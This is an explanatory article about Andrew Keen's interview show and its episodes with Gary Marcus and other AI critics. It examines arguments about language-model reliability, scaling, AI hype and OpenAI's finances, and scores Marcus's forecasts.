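# Andrew Keen's Keen On interviews with Gary Marcus and other critics of the AI industry

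## The show, its host and the critics who appeared on it

*Keen On America* is the daily interview show of Andrew Keen, a British-American writer who has argued for about twenty years that the internet does its users more harm than its makers admit. The show was called *Keen On* for most of its run. It covers politics, history, books and technology, and since late 2022 its guests have included several of the AI industry's best-known critics. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has appeared at least six times, first nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the journalist Karen Hao have also been guests. Between them, these critics have asked whether AI systems are reliable, whether the industry's promises are hype, how much power its companies should have and how the law should respond.

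### Keen and his show

Keen was born in London around 1960, studied history there and political science at Berkeley, and taught at universities in Massachusetts. In 1995 he entered the internet business with Audiocafe.com, a start-up that received money from Intel and SAP and closed in April 2000. He then wrote four books criticizing the internet. *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007) argues that free, user-made content such as blogs, Wikipedia and YouTube undermines the professionals and experts whose work it displaces. *Digital Vertigo* (2012) argues that social networks push people into living in public, so that they lose their privacy and solitude. *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015) focuses more on economics and argues that the internet has produced new monopolists and made its users victims of the system they contribute to. *How to Fix the Future* (2018) proposes remedies through regulation,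 competitive innovation, social responsibility, education, and workers' and consumers' choices.

Not everyone took the books seriously. Tim O'Reilly, the publisher who did much to popularise the phrase "Web 2.0", said Keen was just looking for an angle to sell a book. Still, Keen had made several of the AI critics' arguments about an earlier technology, including complaints about concentrated power and about creative work taken without payment. He is therefore likely to sympathise with them, which makes it more interesting to know how hard he pressed them. He also has a family tie to the AI industry, as his wife, Cassandra Knight, was Google's vice president of litigation and discovery, according to the biographies published with two of the Marcus episodes.

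In June 2010 the technology news site TechCrunch launched a video network with six programmes, including *Keen On*, which Tubefilter's *TechCrunchTV Launches, Media Co’s Gaga For Web Shows* (2010) described as a weekly debate show. It aired on Mondays, according to Adweek's *TechCrunch Launches TechCrunch TV*. The show was still on TechCrunch two years later, when Keen's *Digital Vertigo* came out, and Six Pixels of Separation's *SPOS 309 Digital Vertigo With Andrew Keen* called it a video interview programme. Worth's *Journalist Author Andrew Keen Joins Forces Techonomy Media* announced its move in November 2014 to the media and events company Techonomy, with the biographer Walter Isaacson as the first guest. By 2022 the literary site Lit Hub was carrying it. Keen now publishes it through the newsletter service Substack and podcast platforms.

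The show went from weekly to daily at some point. In June 2026, Keen wrote in *Keen On America* that it had nearly 3,000 episodes. It averaged more than one episode a day between episode 2190, in September 2024, and episode 2794, on 5 February 2026. Recent episodes run from about half an hour to a little under an hour. Most have little to do with AI. Within a few days in June 2026, guests discussed Polish constitutional reform, the failings of GDP and the power of literary agents.

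The show's regular technology segment is *That Was The Week*, a weekly conversation with Keith Teare, a British-American entrepreneur and investor. Teare co-founded the internet company RealNames and was later executive chairman of TechCrunch, the site where the show began. He is usually optimistic about the technology. An episode from the spring of 2026 is titled *Let's Just Say It Out Loud: AI Is Not Dangerous*, and in February, according to Keen On America's notes, he said he had retired software he built for himself because OpenAI's agents did the job better. He is not always as optimistic about the companies. In April, Keen reports, Teare called most of one week at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "awful".

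Keen's view of the industry also changes, and a listener could not safely predict from his four books which side he would take in a given week. At the end of January 2026, he was asking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI bosses would grow up. By March, Keen On America was quoting Keen as saying, "Whether you like Amodei or not, at least he's a leader."

### The guests

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who came to AI from research on how children learn language. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* introduces him as the founder of Robust.AI and of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning firm that Uber bought in 2016. His books include *The Algebraic Mind*, *Kluge*, the bestseller *Guitar Zero* and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *Rebooting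 AI* (2019), which asks how to build AI that people can trust. *Taming Silicon Valley* came out on 17 September 2024. According to Hendrix's *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), the book's main charge is that AI companies want the public to bear the costs of the damage their products do.

Marcus criticises the present approach to AI and favours neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks (the learning systems behind today's chatbots) to explicit rules, logic or structured knowledge. He has held this position for decades. When he argues that the dominant method is nearing its limits, he is also arguing for his preferred alternative. That is relevant when weighing his criticism, but it doesn't refute it.

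Bender and Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype. They regard much of the talk about machines with general intelligence as part of the industry's sales pitch, whereas Marcus thinks such machines will come eventually. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model that produces likely text without understanding it or meaning anything by it. Hanna worked on AI ethics at Google and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent group founded by Bender's co-author Timnit Gebru.

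Hao is a reporter who trained as an engineer and covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Her book *Empire of AI* was published in May 2025, the same month as *The AI Con*. It is a history of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and it compares the AI companies to colonial empires in the way they take data, labour and natural resources. Her case rests largely on interviews and reporting, so it is a different kind of claim from a forecast about what a technology can do.

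### What they are arguing about

A large language model, or LLM, is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions fit real text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all run on models of this kind. The basic procedure has no step that checks statements against the world, though developers have since added tools such as web search and code execution. Much of the dispute about reliability is over how far such additions can make up for the missing step.

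Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, computing power and parameters, without changing its basic design. It worked very well for several years, and the industry bet heavily that it would keep working. Marcus's quarrel with OpenAI is largely about that bet.

The AI industry's work is supposed to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Speakers on the show differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so their predicted dates are harder to compare than they look. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2090 may disagree about the pace of progress, or they may define AGI differently.

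### Marcus's six appearances

| Date | Subject | What Keen's published notes contain |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | AI and writing | A stock introduction and a biography |
| 30 December 2022 | Human intelligence and the liberal arts as AI spreads | A stock introduction and a biography |
| September 2024 | *Taming Silicon Valley* (episode 2190) | One paragraph on the book, and biographies |
| Around the turn of 2025 | When AGI will arrive (episode 2289) | One paragraph with a short quotation, and biographies |
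| Late summer 2025, probably August | OpenAI after the release of its model GPT-5 | One paragraph with two short quotations, and five numbered takeaways |
| December 2025 or early January 2026 | The year ahead | One paragraph, ending in questions |

The last four dates are approximate. Keen On America's notes to episode 2190 describe *Taming Silicon Valley* as new, which fits the month the book was published. Episode 2289 came ninety-nine episodes later, which suggests December 2024 at the show's usual pace. The conversation about GPT-5 must be later than 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released the model. The notes refer to a record $1 billion that OpenAI made "last month", which suggests August because OpenAI first reached that level of revenue in July. The look ahead to 2026 probably went out before the middle of January, since it is not in a run of about twenty episodes up to 5 February.

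No known appearance dates from before November 2022 or from later in 2026. Marcus was still publishing, though. Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, a list of his articles for the magazine, includes one from 15 May 2026 on the large number of American AI bills. The show releases so many episodes that six appearances is best treated as a minimum.

### What the episode notes can and cannot show

The notes to these six episodes contain a mixture of quotations from Marcus, Keen's summary of the conversation, publicity material and, in one case, a list of takeaways, but no transcript. These materials vary in how reliably they show what anyone said.

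There is almost no information about what was said in the two 2022 conversations. Lit Hub's *Why We're Going to Need More Human Intelligence and More Liberal Arts* describes the show and includes a biography of Marcus, but does not describe the discussion. One of the 2022 entries in Keen On America is generic enough to fit either episode. The long title of the December conversation suggests a thesis, but it could be Marcus's, Keen's or an editor's.

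From 2024 on, Keen writes a full paragraph, usually an admiring one. He calls Marcus "outspoken or prescient" in one and his warnings "eerily accurate" in another. The biography with episode 2190 credits Marcus with "anticipating many of the current limitations decades in advance". GBH's *Gary Marcus*, a speaker page at the Boston public broadcaster, uses the same words. This praise is standard publicity copy rather than Keen's own, and it carries no weight as a judgement on Marcus's record.

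Keen's paragraphs also mix quotation and paraphrase. In the notes to episode 2289 of Keen On America, he quotes Marcus as saying "of course we are getting to AGI eventually", but gives the dates (not 2027, perhaps not 2050, but by 2100) in his own words and leaves out any qualifications Marcus attached to them.

The takeaways need the most care. Keen On America's list for the GPT-5 conversation presents most of its points as facts, and only one is attributed to Marcus, a prediction about OpenAI making money from its users' personal data. The rest could have come from Marcus, Keen or whoever wrote up the list. An AI model is known to have helped with at least one of the show's lists, which is another possible source of error. The GPT-5 list wrongly gives the chipmaker Nvidia a market value of $5 trillion, a level the company did not reach until the end of October 2025, two months or more after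 the conversation seems to have taken place. Marcus may have misspoken, but it would be unfair to blame him for the mistake based on the list alone.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what Keen himself said in the interviews. According to the show's standing description, he "cross-examines" his guests, but the notes to the Marcus episodes don't record any question he put to Marcus or any objection he raised. Keen seems to tease Marcus in the notes. He writes of "Marcusian humility" when Marcus says that Altman is becoming more like him, and he opens the look ahead to 2026 by saying that Marcus "claims to just be an AI 'realist'". But teasing Marcus in print afterwards doesn't show that Keen challenged him in the interview. The notes' friendly tone is also weak evidence that he went easy on Marcus, since they are there to attract listeners.

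The notes for all six Marcus conversations are less detailed than later ones partly because they predate a change in format. The notes for 3 February 2026 are a single paragraph, while those for 4 February have a one-line teaser, a summary and time-stamped chapters. Later notes sometimes report Keen's challenges directly. In June 2026, for instance, he told the consultant Kate O'Neill that she sounded like a well-prompted language model, and the notes include her answer.

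When Marcus has written about the same subject as an episode, his own text is a safer guide to his views than the episode notes. The notes to Keen On America's look-ahead episode include the question of what he predicts for 2026, but not his answer. Marcus answers it in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where his first prediction is that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

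## Whether language models can be relied on and lead to general intelligence

Marcus's case against LLMs starts from how they produce text and ends with the claim that scaling alone will not turn them into AGI. It has five steps:

1. An LLM learns patterns in how people use words and predicts text from those patterns.
2. It has no dependable model of the world that the words describe.
3. So it fails unpredictably, above all on problems unlike the ones in its training data.
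4. More data and computing power make the text better without curing this kind of failure.
5. So AGI will need other methods, such as neurosymbolic AI.

Only the last two steps appear in the notes to Marcus's episodes, and the notes give no reasons for them. The takeaways that Keen On America published with the GPT-5 conversation include diminishing returns from scaling and a need for "neuro-symbolic AI and other paradigms". In the notes to the look-ahead episode, Keen credits Marcus with warnings about the limitations of LLMs but doesn't specify them. Marcus may well have explained his reasons on air. The reasons set out below come from his own essays and a talk he gave elsewhere, so Keen's listeners may not have heard them in this form.

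### Why Marcus thinks the failures are built in

Marcus made most of the argument in *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a 2026 World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene. He said that if you generate text from the frequencies of word pairs in English, it is recognisably English. Strings of three words give better text, and strings of seven look very good. He therefore wasn't surprised that models with vastly more data wrote fluently. In his view, they were approximating more closely how people use words, which is different from understanding what the words are about.

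Marcus's main example of the missing world model is chess. The world of chess consists of only a board, some pieces, a few rules and a record of the moves so far. LLMs are trained on the rules and a great many games, yet Marcus says they still make illegal moves, and that a chess cartridge for a 1970s Atari console can beat ChatGPT. The cartridge wins because its programmers built in a model of the board. An LLM would have to form one from its data, as Marcus's daughter did when she learned the game. Children also form models of fictional worlds. Those who know some Harry Potter understand that its characters can fly on broomsticks, and can reason about what else must then be possible. Marcus called forming such models the hardest open problem in AI.

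Marcus's claim about unpredictable failure goes back to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained neural networks to return whatever binary number they received, but every number in the training set had the same last digit. The networks learned the examples and handled most new numbers with that last digit, but failed on numbers with the other one. A person sees at once that the output is the input, but the networks had learned something that matched this rule only for numbers like the examples. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. *GPT-5*, an essay Marcus wrote in August 2025, cites an Arizona State University study which found that models' written-out reasoning also failed outside their training distribution. He took this as confirmation that the weakness remained after 27 years of progress.

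This is why, on his account, scaling helps but doesn't solve the problem. More data enlarges the region in which the model does well, but some problems will always fall outside it. His argument is weaker if the region grows large enough, because most of the problems people care about could then fall inside it and the remaining failures would matter less. Something like this has happened to his own examples. In 2020 he published easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 answered most of them. He then wrote 15 new ones for GPT-3, and GPT-4 answered most of those. Marcus can correctly reply that new failures of the same kind kept appearing. But it's hard to say when two failures are of the same kind, and his claim is difficult to test if he can always find a new one.

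### From the act of writing to GPT-5

The earliest version of the argument on the show was in a conversation between Marcus and Keen, which Literary Hub listed on 21 November 2022 as "Why Smart Machines Will Probably Never Replicate the Human Act of Writing". Only the title survives. If the title meant that machines would not write competent prose, it was wrong as soon as ChatGPT came out. Marcus has since told Greene that a chatbot can produce a great poem in the style of a drunken sailor, and that one could call an LLM creative in the way an ordinary person is, though not in the way Bob Dylan is.

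In *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?* (2026), Keen introduced an episode about a book that Teare had written with AI in a week. Teare called it "a realization of my individual self, not an alienation of it". The book is evidence that a machine can do much of the work of writing. But it doesn't settle the matter if "the human act of writing" means working out what one thinks and wanting to tell someone. By Teare's account, the desire to tell someone was still his. Without a recording, nobody can say which meaning Marcus had in mind, or whether the title was his.

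By episode 2289 he was predicting AGI by 2100, though perhaps not by 2050. This is consistent with the five steps, which concern only what LLMs lack, although Keen presents it as an admission. According to Keen On America's notes, the technology that eventually achieves AGI probably hasn't been invented yet. That is a much stronger claim than that LLMs need help from symbolic methods, which have existed since the 1950s.

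The show's takeaways describe GPT-5 as barely different from GPT-4.1 and as the release that "shattered the industry's faith in scaling". Marcus was a little kinder in his essay, which has more detail. He used the model for about an hour, found that it got several of his first questions right, and wrote that it was "not a terrible model", though it went badly wrong when he tried images. Others found that it still broke the rules of chess, and it scored below xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Marcus's main complaint was that GPT-5 didn't seem like a radical advance on the model before it, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 each had.

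GPT-5's disappointing reception was only weak evidence of diminishing returns from scaling, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the computing power it took to train, so outsiders could not tell how much it had been scaled up. Reactions to the model also conflated two conclusions. The first was that AI progress was slowing down, and the results of 2026 count against it. The second was that progress no longer came mainly from making the same kind of model bigger. Marcus relies on this second conclusion when he tells Greene that most recent gains come from the "harness", the conventional software that developers wrap around a model.

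The takeaways also include the complaint that the field's concentration on LLMs has produced "the least intellectual diversification in AI's 80-year history". This complaint doesn't depend on GPT-5 being bad, because an industry that puts nearly all its money on one method takes a risk even when the method is doing well.

### Parrots, meaning and calculators

Bender and Hanna are often grouped with Marcus, but they make a different argument. The "stochastic parrot" claim, which Keen On America lists first among the takeaways from their episode, is about the nature of the text a model produces. If the claim is true, it would be true even of a model that never made a mistake. Marcus wants better machines that actually represent the world, but nothing in the notes suggests that adding a symbolic module would satisfy Bender and Hanna.

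AI companies like to compare their products to electricity, as a technology that will serve every purpose. According to the notes, Bender and Hanna separately claim that LLMs are too unreliable and too limited for the comparison. This claim can be tested by measurement. People build on electricity because it behaves the same way every time they flip the switch, so the relevant question is how consistent a model is, and its best performance hardly matters. The wording of the notes needs some caution because the takeaways come "with a little help from Claude", which is an LLM.

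In June 2026, Keen accused the consultant Kate O'Neill of sounding like a well-prompted language model and asked what she was saying that Claude couldn't. She answered, in Keen On America's *What Makes Us Human?*, that meaning comes from joining language to bodily experience, so machines process information statistically while people process it meaningfully. This is a serious position, but it doesn't answer his question, which was about what she said and not how she came to say it. Claude could produce her answer word for word. If the difference lies entirely in the process, no conversation will reveal it, and it does little to help an employer or a patient decide whether to rely on the output. In the notes, Keen left open whether she had passed his test.

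Teare describes AI in nearly the same way but takes the opposite attitude toward it. In Keen On's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* he calls AI a "word-counting machine", a large statistical engine no cleverer than a calculator. He argues that it has no awareness and no plan, so the danger lies in what people do with it. Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, answers that intelligence emerges from the brain even though its neurons are dumb. Teare replies that an AI can only do what humans allow it to do, which changes the subject from what the system is to what it has access to.

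The novelist Stephen Marche came on the show to talk about generative AI as the "pocket calculator of language", which suggests an everyday tool. The comparison is odd because people trust calculators for giving the right answer every time, and Marcus denies that LLMs do this. A system can also be unsafe without having plans or desires. For example, a program with access to someone's email can delete the wrong messages.

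### How small errors add up

Reliability matters most when a system works in many steps. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools) gets each step right 98% of the time. Suppose too that the task has 50 steps, that the errors are independent, and that a single one spoils the result. The chance of success is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To finish nine such tasks in ten, the agent would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

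Real agents can do better because they can correct their mistakes, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again. If the agent in the example catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 2% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps without one rises to about 90%. That only works if the errors can be detected. A failed software test is easy to notice, but a false assumption in a business plan can go unnoticed for months, and a model that has misread a picture may misread it the same way when it checks.

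OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes figures on its own staff's use of agents that give a rough idea of how errors accumulate over longer tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If errors accumulated steadily with length, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%, well below the estimated 35%. The longer tasks may be of a different kind, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but the result is what one would expect if agents recover from some of their mistakes.

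The figures support Marcus only in part. Agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says humans remain central to AI development. But success doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the technology has hit a wall. In September OpenAI had already said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

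### Easy questions and hard proofs

The best recent evidence on consistency comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to find the failure absurd for a system that does advanced mathematics.

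The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and the variants within a family of questions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Part of the drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right would all be right only 89% of the time. Errors add up in the same way for a user who relies on the model repeatedly. With four attempts per question, the same models got at least one right answer in every family, so they mostly had the ability but did not use it consistently.

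This supports the claim that LLMs fail in ways their users can't easily foresee, but it fits Marcus's explanation less well. He expects models to be weak at abstract rules, where they did comparatively well. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text and symbols. The questions are also a deliberately adversarial sample, so 86% isn't an estimate of the success rate in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues tested single answers without tools, to measure the model without its harness.

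Some of the strongest evidence in favor of language models comes from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and describes at least three of the results as being of the highest theoretical interest. About 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

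Earlier in the year Marcus had told Greene that he had not seen many good results showing autonomous discovery, but now there were hundreds. He called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but was sceptical about what followed from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that a gifted mathematician guided the work for months, and that the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't carry over to much else.

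The point about human guidance applies well to Riemann but is much weaker for the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate that those results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which leaves little room for a mathematician to steer. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected instead that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its method or its failure rate. It has since emerged that the model made headway on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in eleven. Marcus allowed that the system might be either a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality.

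Marcus's strongest argument is about verification. In mathematics, developers can generate endless practice problems and check every answer, so models can learn from their errors and users can discard bad proofs. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. But verification can't fully explain where models do well, because OpenAI's agents had their best results, 79%, at monitoring training runs and only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, even though code is easier to test automatically. The comparison with Deep Blue is also too quick, because a theorem, unlike a chess victory, is something other people can use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with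 them, some of practical value.

### Whether today's systems are already hybrids

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, complicates everyone's position. The ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a system has to discover. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness, and beat human performance on 96% of the levels. As it played, it wrote itself compact symbolic notes about the state of the game and what each control did. That looks very much like building a model of a new world from observation, which Marcus had told Greene nobody knew how to make a machine do.

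Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. On this reading, the industry has quietly adopted his approach while still advertising scale. He had already described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as neurosymbolic because ordinary symbolic software surrounds its LLM, and Google DeepMind had built an explicitly hybrid system for olympiad mathematics. The ARC result supports his view, since changing the harness raised the same model's score by 36 points. Long proofs also need something to check their steps, because a chain of a thousand unchecked steps, each 98% reliable, would succeed only about twice in a billion attempts.

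The other answer is that these systems show Marcus was at least partly wrong. Human mathematicians and programmers also use Lean, Python and the loops in a harness. Most of these tools are old, but the networks became good enough to use them only between 2022 and 2026. In Astra's case the LLM apparently wrote the symbolic notes itself, and nobody has shown that OpenAI built in a separate module for the purpose. If so, a neural network learned to do what Marcus said would need another kind of machinery. And if any LLM with access to a calculator counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus can credit every success to his theory and still blame every failure on LLMs.

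Both answers are partly right, and which one is better depends on what Marcus was predicting. He looks right that a bare LLM would not reach AGI simply by growing, and few developers now build their best products that way. But he was much too pessimistic about what systems with an LLM at their centre could do. He says the key question about Astra is how robust its world-building is, and he expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Outsiders can't tell how robust it is without more information from OpenAI.

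According to the notes to episode 2289, Marcus thought the technology that would lead to AGI probably hadn't been invented yet. If Astra is the sort of system he has been asking for, an important part of that technology already exists, and 2100 begins to look very late for AGI. If it isn't, he needs some other explanation of how an LLM learned the rules of worlds it had never seen.

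## Hype, the AI bubble and Marcus's forecasts

People on Keen's show use "hype" for three different complaints: AI companies overstate what their models can do, customers buy the models for fear of missing out, and investors pay too much for shares in the companies. One complaint can be true without the others. For example, investors can overpay for shares in a company whose product is very useful, and a company can exaggerate what its product does even when customers would have bought it anyway.

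Two examples of overstatement come from OpenAI. According to Marcus in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Altman called GPT-5 a significant step on the path to AGI, then days later told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that in September 2026 OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

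In Keen On America's summary, Bender and Hanna say that marketing has done more than technical innovation to drive the AI "revolution", by making people afraid of being left behind. This could happen, because a manager who buys because rivals are buying adds to the sales figures that frighten the next manager. Those figures are then weak evidence that the product is useful. The "tokenmaxxing" of early 2026, a fashion for using as much AI as possible, looks like an example. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, says it peaked in May and has since died. If fear had been the main source of demand, sales should have suffered. Instead, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company's growth sped up after June, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that its sales to businesses more than doubled in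 a year. Fear probably explains some of the purchases, but it does not explain overall demand well.

### OpenAI's cash

Keen On America makes the investment complaint most fully in its takeaways from the 2025 conversation about GPT-5. It lists OpenAI's record revenue of $1 billion in a month, losses of about $1 billion a month, and enough cash for another 6 to 18 months. It adds that OpenAI's $300 billion valuation props up the chipmaker Nvidia. If one major AI company failed or bought fewer chips, it says, the damage could spread to pension funds and be worse than the dot-com crash.

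The revenue figure was right, and the loss was about right. The Information reported that autumn that OpenAI had burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and expected to burn $8.5 billion for the year, which leaves $1 billion a month for the second half. The $300 billion valuation dated from a March funding round, and by October employees were selling shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The list's mistake about Nvidia, which was worth a little over $4 trillion at the time, barely affects the argument. The bigger weakness is the idea that OpenAI was propping up Nvidia, because Nvidia's largest customers were profitable companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

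Counting from August 2025, OpenAI's cash would have run out between February 2026 and February 2027. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026. In November, according to Deutscher, it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. OpenAI is now very unlikely to run out of cash by February 2027. But the estimate of its remaining cash assumed no new funding, so it was not a forecast of bankruptcy. The same takeaways included a prediction that Altman would keep raising money at ever-higher valuations, and he has.

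OpenAI's losses have grown about as fast as its revenue. Landymore, citing the *Financial Times*, reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter, or $4.5 billion a month. Annualised revenue of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. The comparison is rough because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, but OpenAI seems to lose about a dollar for every dollar it takes in, as it did in August 2025, when both amounts were less than a quarter as large. It also has more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres, about 13 years of revenue at the present rate.

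Investors have become harder to persuade. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to close the round at the start of December. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion.

The autumn of 2026 also tested the warning about contagion. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. Two days later, AI stocks fell on news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had thought. On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a personal scandal, and the company's value dropped below $4 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was at one point more than 11% below its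 October record. Then Nvidia gave Huang his job back, and the index rose nearly 5% in a day, according to International Business Times' *S&P 500 Surges Nearly 5% to Snap Seven-Day Losing Streak* (2026).

By 1 December the index had made up more than half of its losses and stood 5.3% below its record, while Nvidia was still down by about 34%, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). So trouble at one or two AI companies does spread, but so far much less than feared in the takeaways. In the dot-com crash the S&P 500 lost about half its value. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) points out that Nvidia was already falling before Huang left, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scandal from doubts about what AI companies are worth.

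### How Keen came to treat Marcus as vindicated

Keen was already calling Marcus prescient in September 2024. After GPT-5 launched, he wrote that even Altman seemed to want to be Gary Marcus, and he quoted Marcus as saying of Altman that "he's becoming like me". The comparison had some basis, since Altman, who had called Marcus a "troll", was now playing down AGI and conceding that AI might be in a bubble. Marcus tells the same story with the same joke in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, so Keen's notes mostly repeat Marcus's own account of his vindication. Altman's change of tone is decent evidence that he had promised too much, but weaker evidence that Marcus had the right explanation, since any chief executive has reason to lower expectations after a poor launch.

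A few months later Keen described 2025 as "the year scripted by Gary Marcus in 2024" and called Marcus's warnings "eerily accurate". Keen On America's notes then include the unanswered question of whether Marcus is "really the Cassandra" who sees the future of AI before the rest of Silicon Valley.

The comparison with Cassandra doesn't fit very well, because she was always right and nobody believed her. Plenty of people believed Marcus by then, and in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* he lists favourable coverage by CNN, *The New Yorker* and *The Wall Street Journal* soon after GPT-5 came out. He has also been wrong, as he sometimes admits. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he says he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round in 2024.

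### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, and at the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the 17 were predictions that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, thin profits or weak American regulation. Predictions of no change from one year to the next are usually right. Some of the predictions were also loosely worded. For example, Marcus predicted that hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, would "continue to haunt generative AI", and he judged for himself whether they had.

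In his defence, predicting no change was contested at the time. Marcus was answering Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus published the whole list of forecasts in advance, so anyone can regrade it.

A more serious problem is that the count leaves out the riskier predictions. For example, Marcus predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from a little over $150 billion to $500 billion.

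Marcus made seven predictions for 2026, the last of which was about the other six. The table lists six of the seven and scores five of those.

| Prediction for 2026 | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 | It has not arrived, with a year still to run | Right so far |
| Humanoid robots for the home will be "all demo and very little product" | Depends on how the robots perform in customers' homes, which demonstrations cannot settle | Not scored |
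| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate | GPT-6 Astra counts, if a language model that writes its own symbolic notes is neurosymbolic | Probably right |
| People will remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble | Nvidia and the S&P 500 set records in October 2026 | Wrong about the year |
| The backlash against AI will grow, and AI will be an issue in the midterm elections | Candidates of both parties campaigned on it | Right |
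| These predictions will do worse than those for 2025 | One miss in four, against one in 17 | Right |

The election prediction is the best of these because it was specific and had a deadline. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, describes campaigns on job losses, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres and on children's use of chatbots. Marcus's prediction about his own predictions is less impressive, because it comes true whenever enough of the others fail. His reason for it was generous to researchers, who he said had become more open to new ideas and might therefore surprise him, but his one clear miss was about the stock market.

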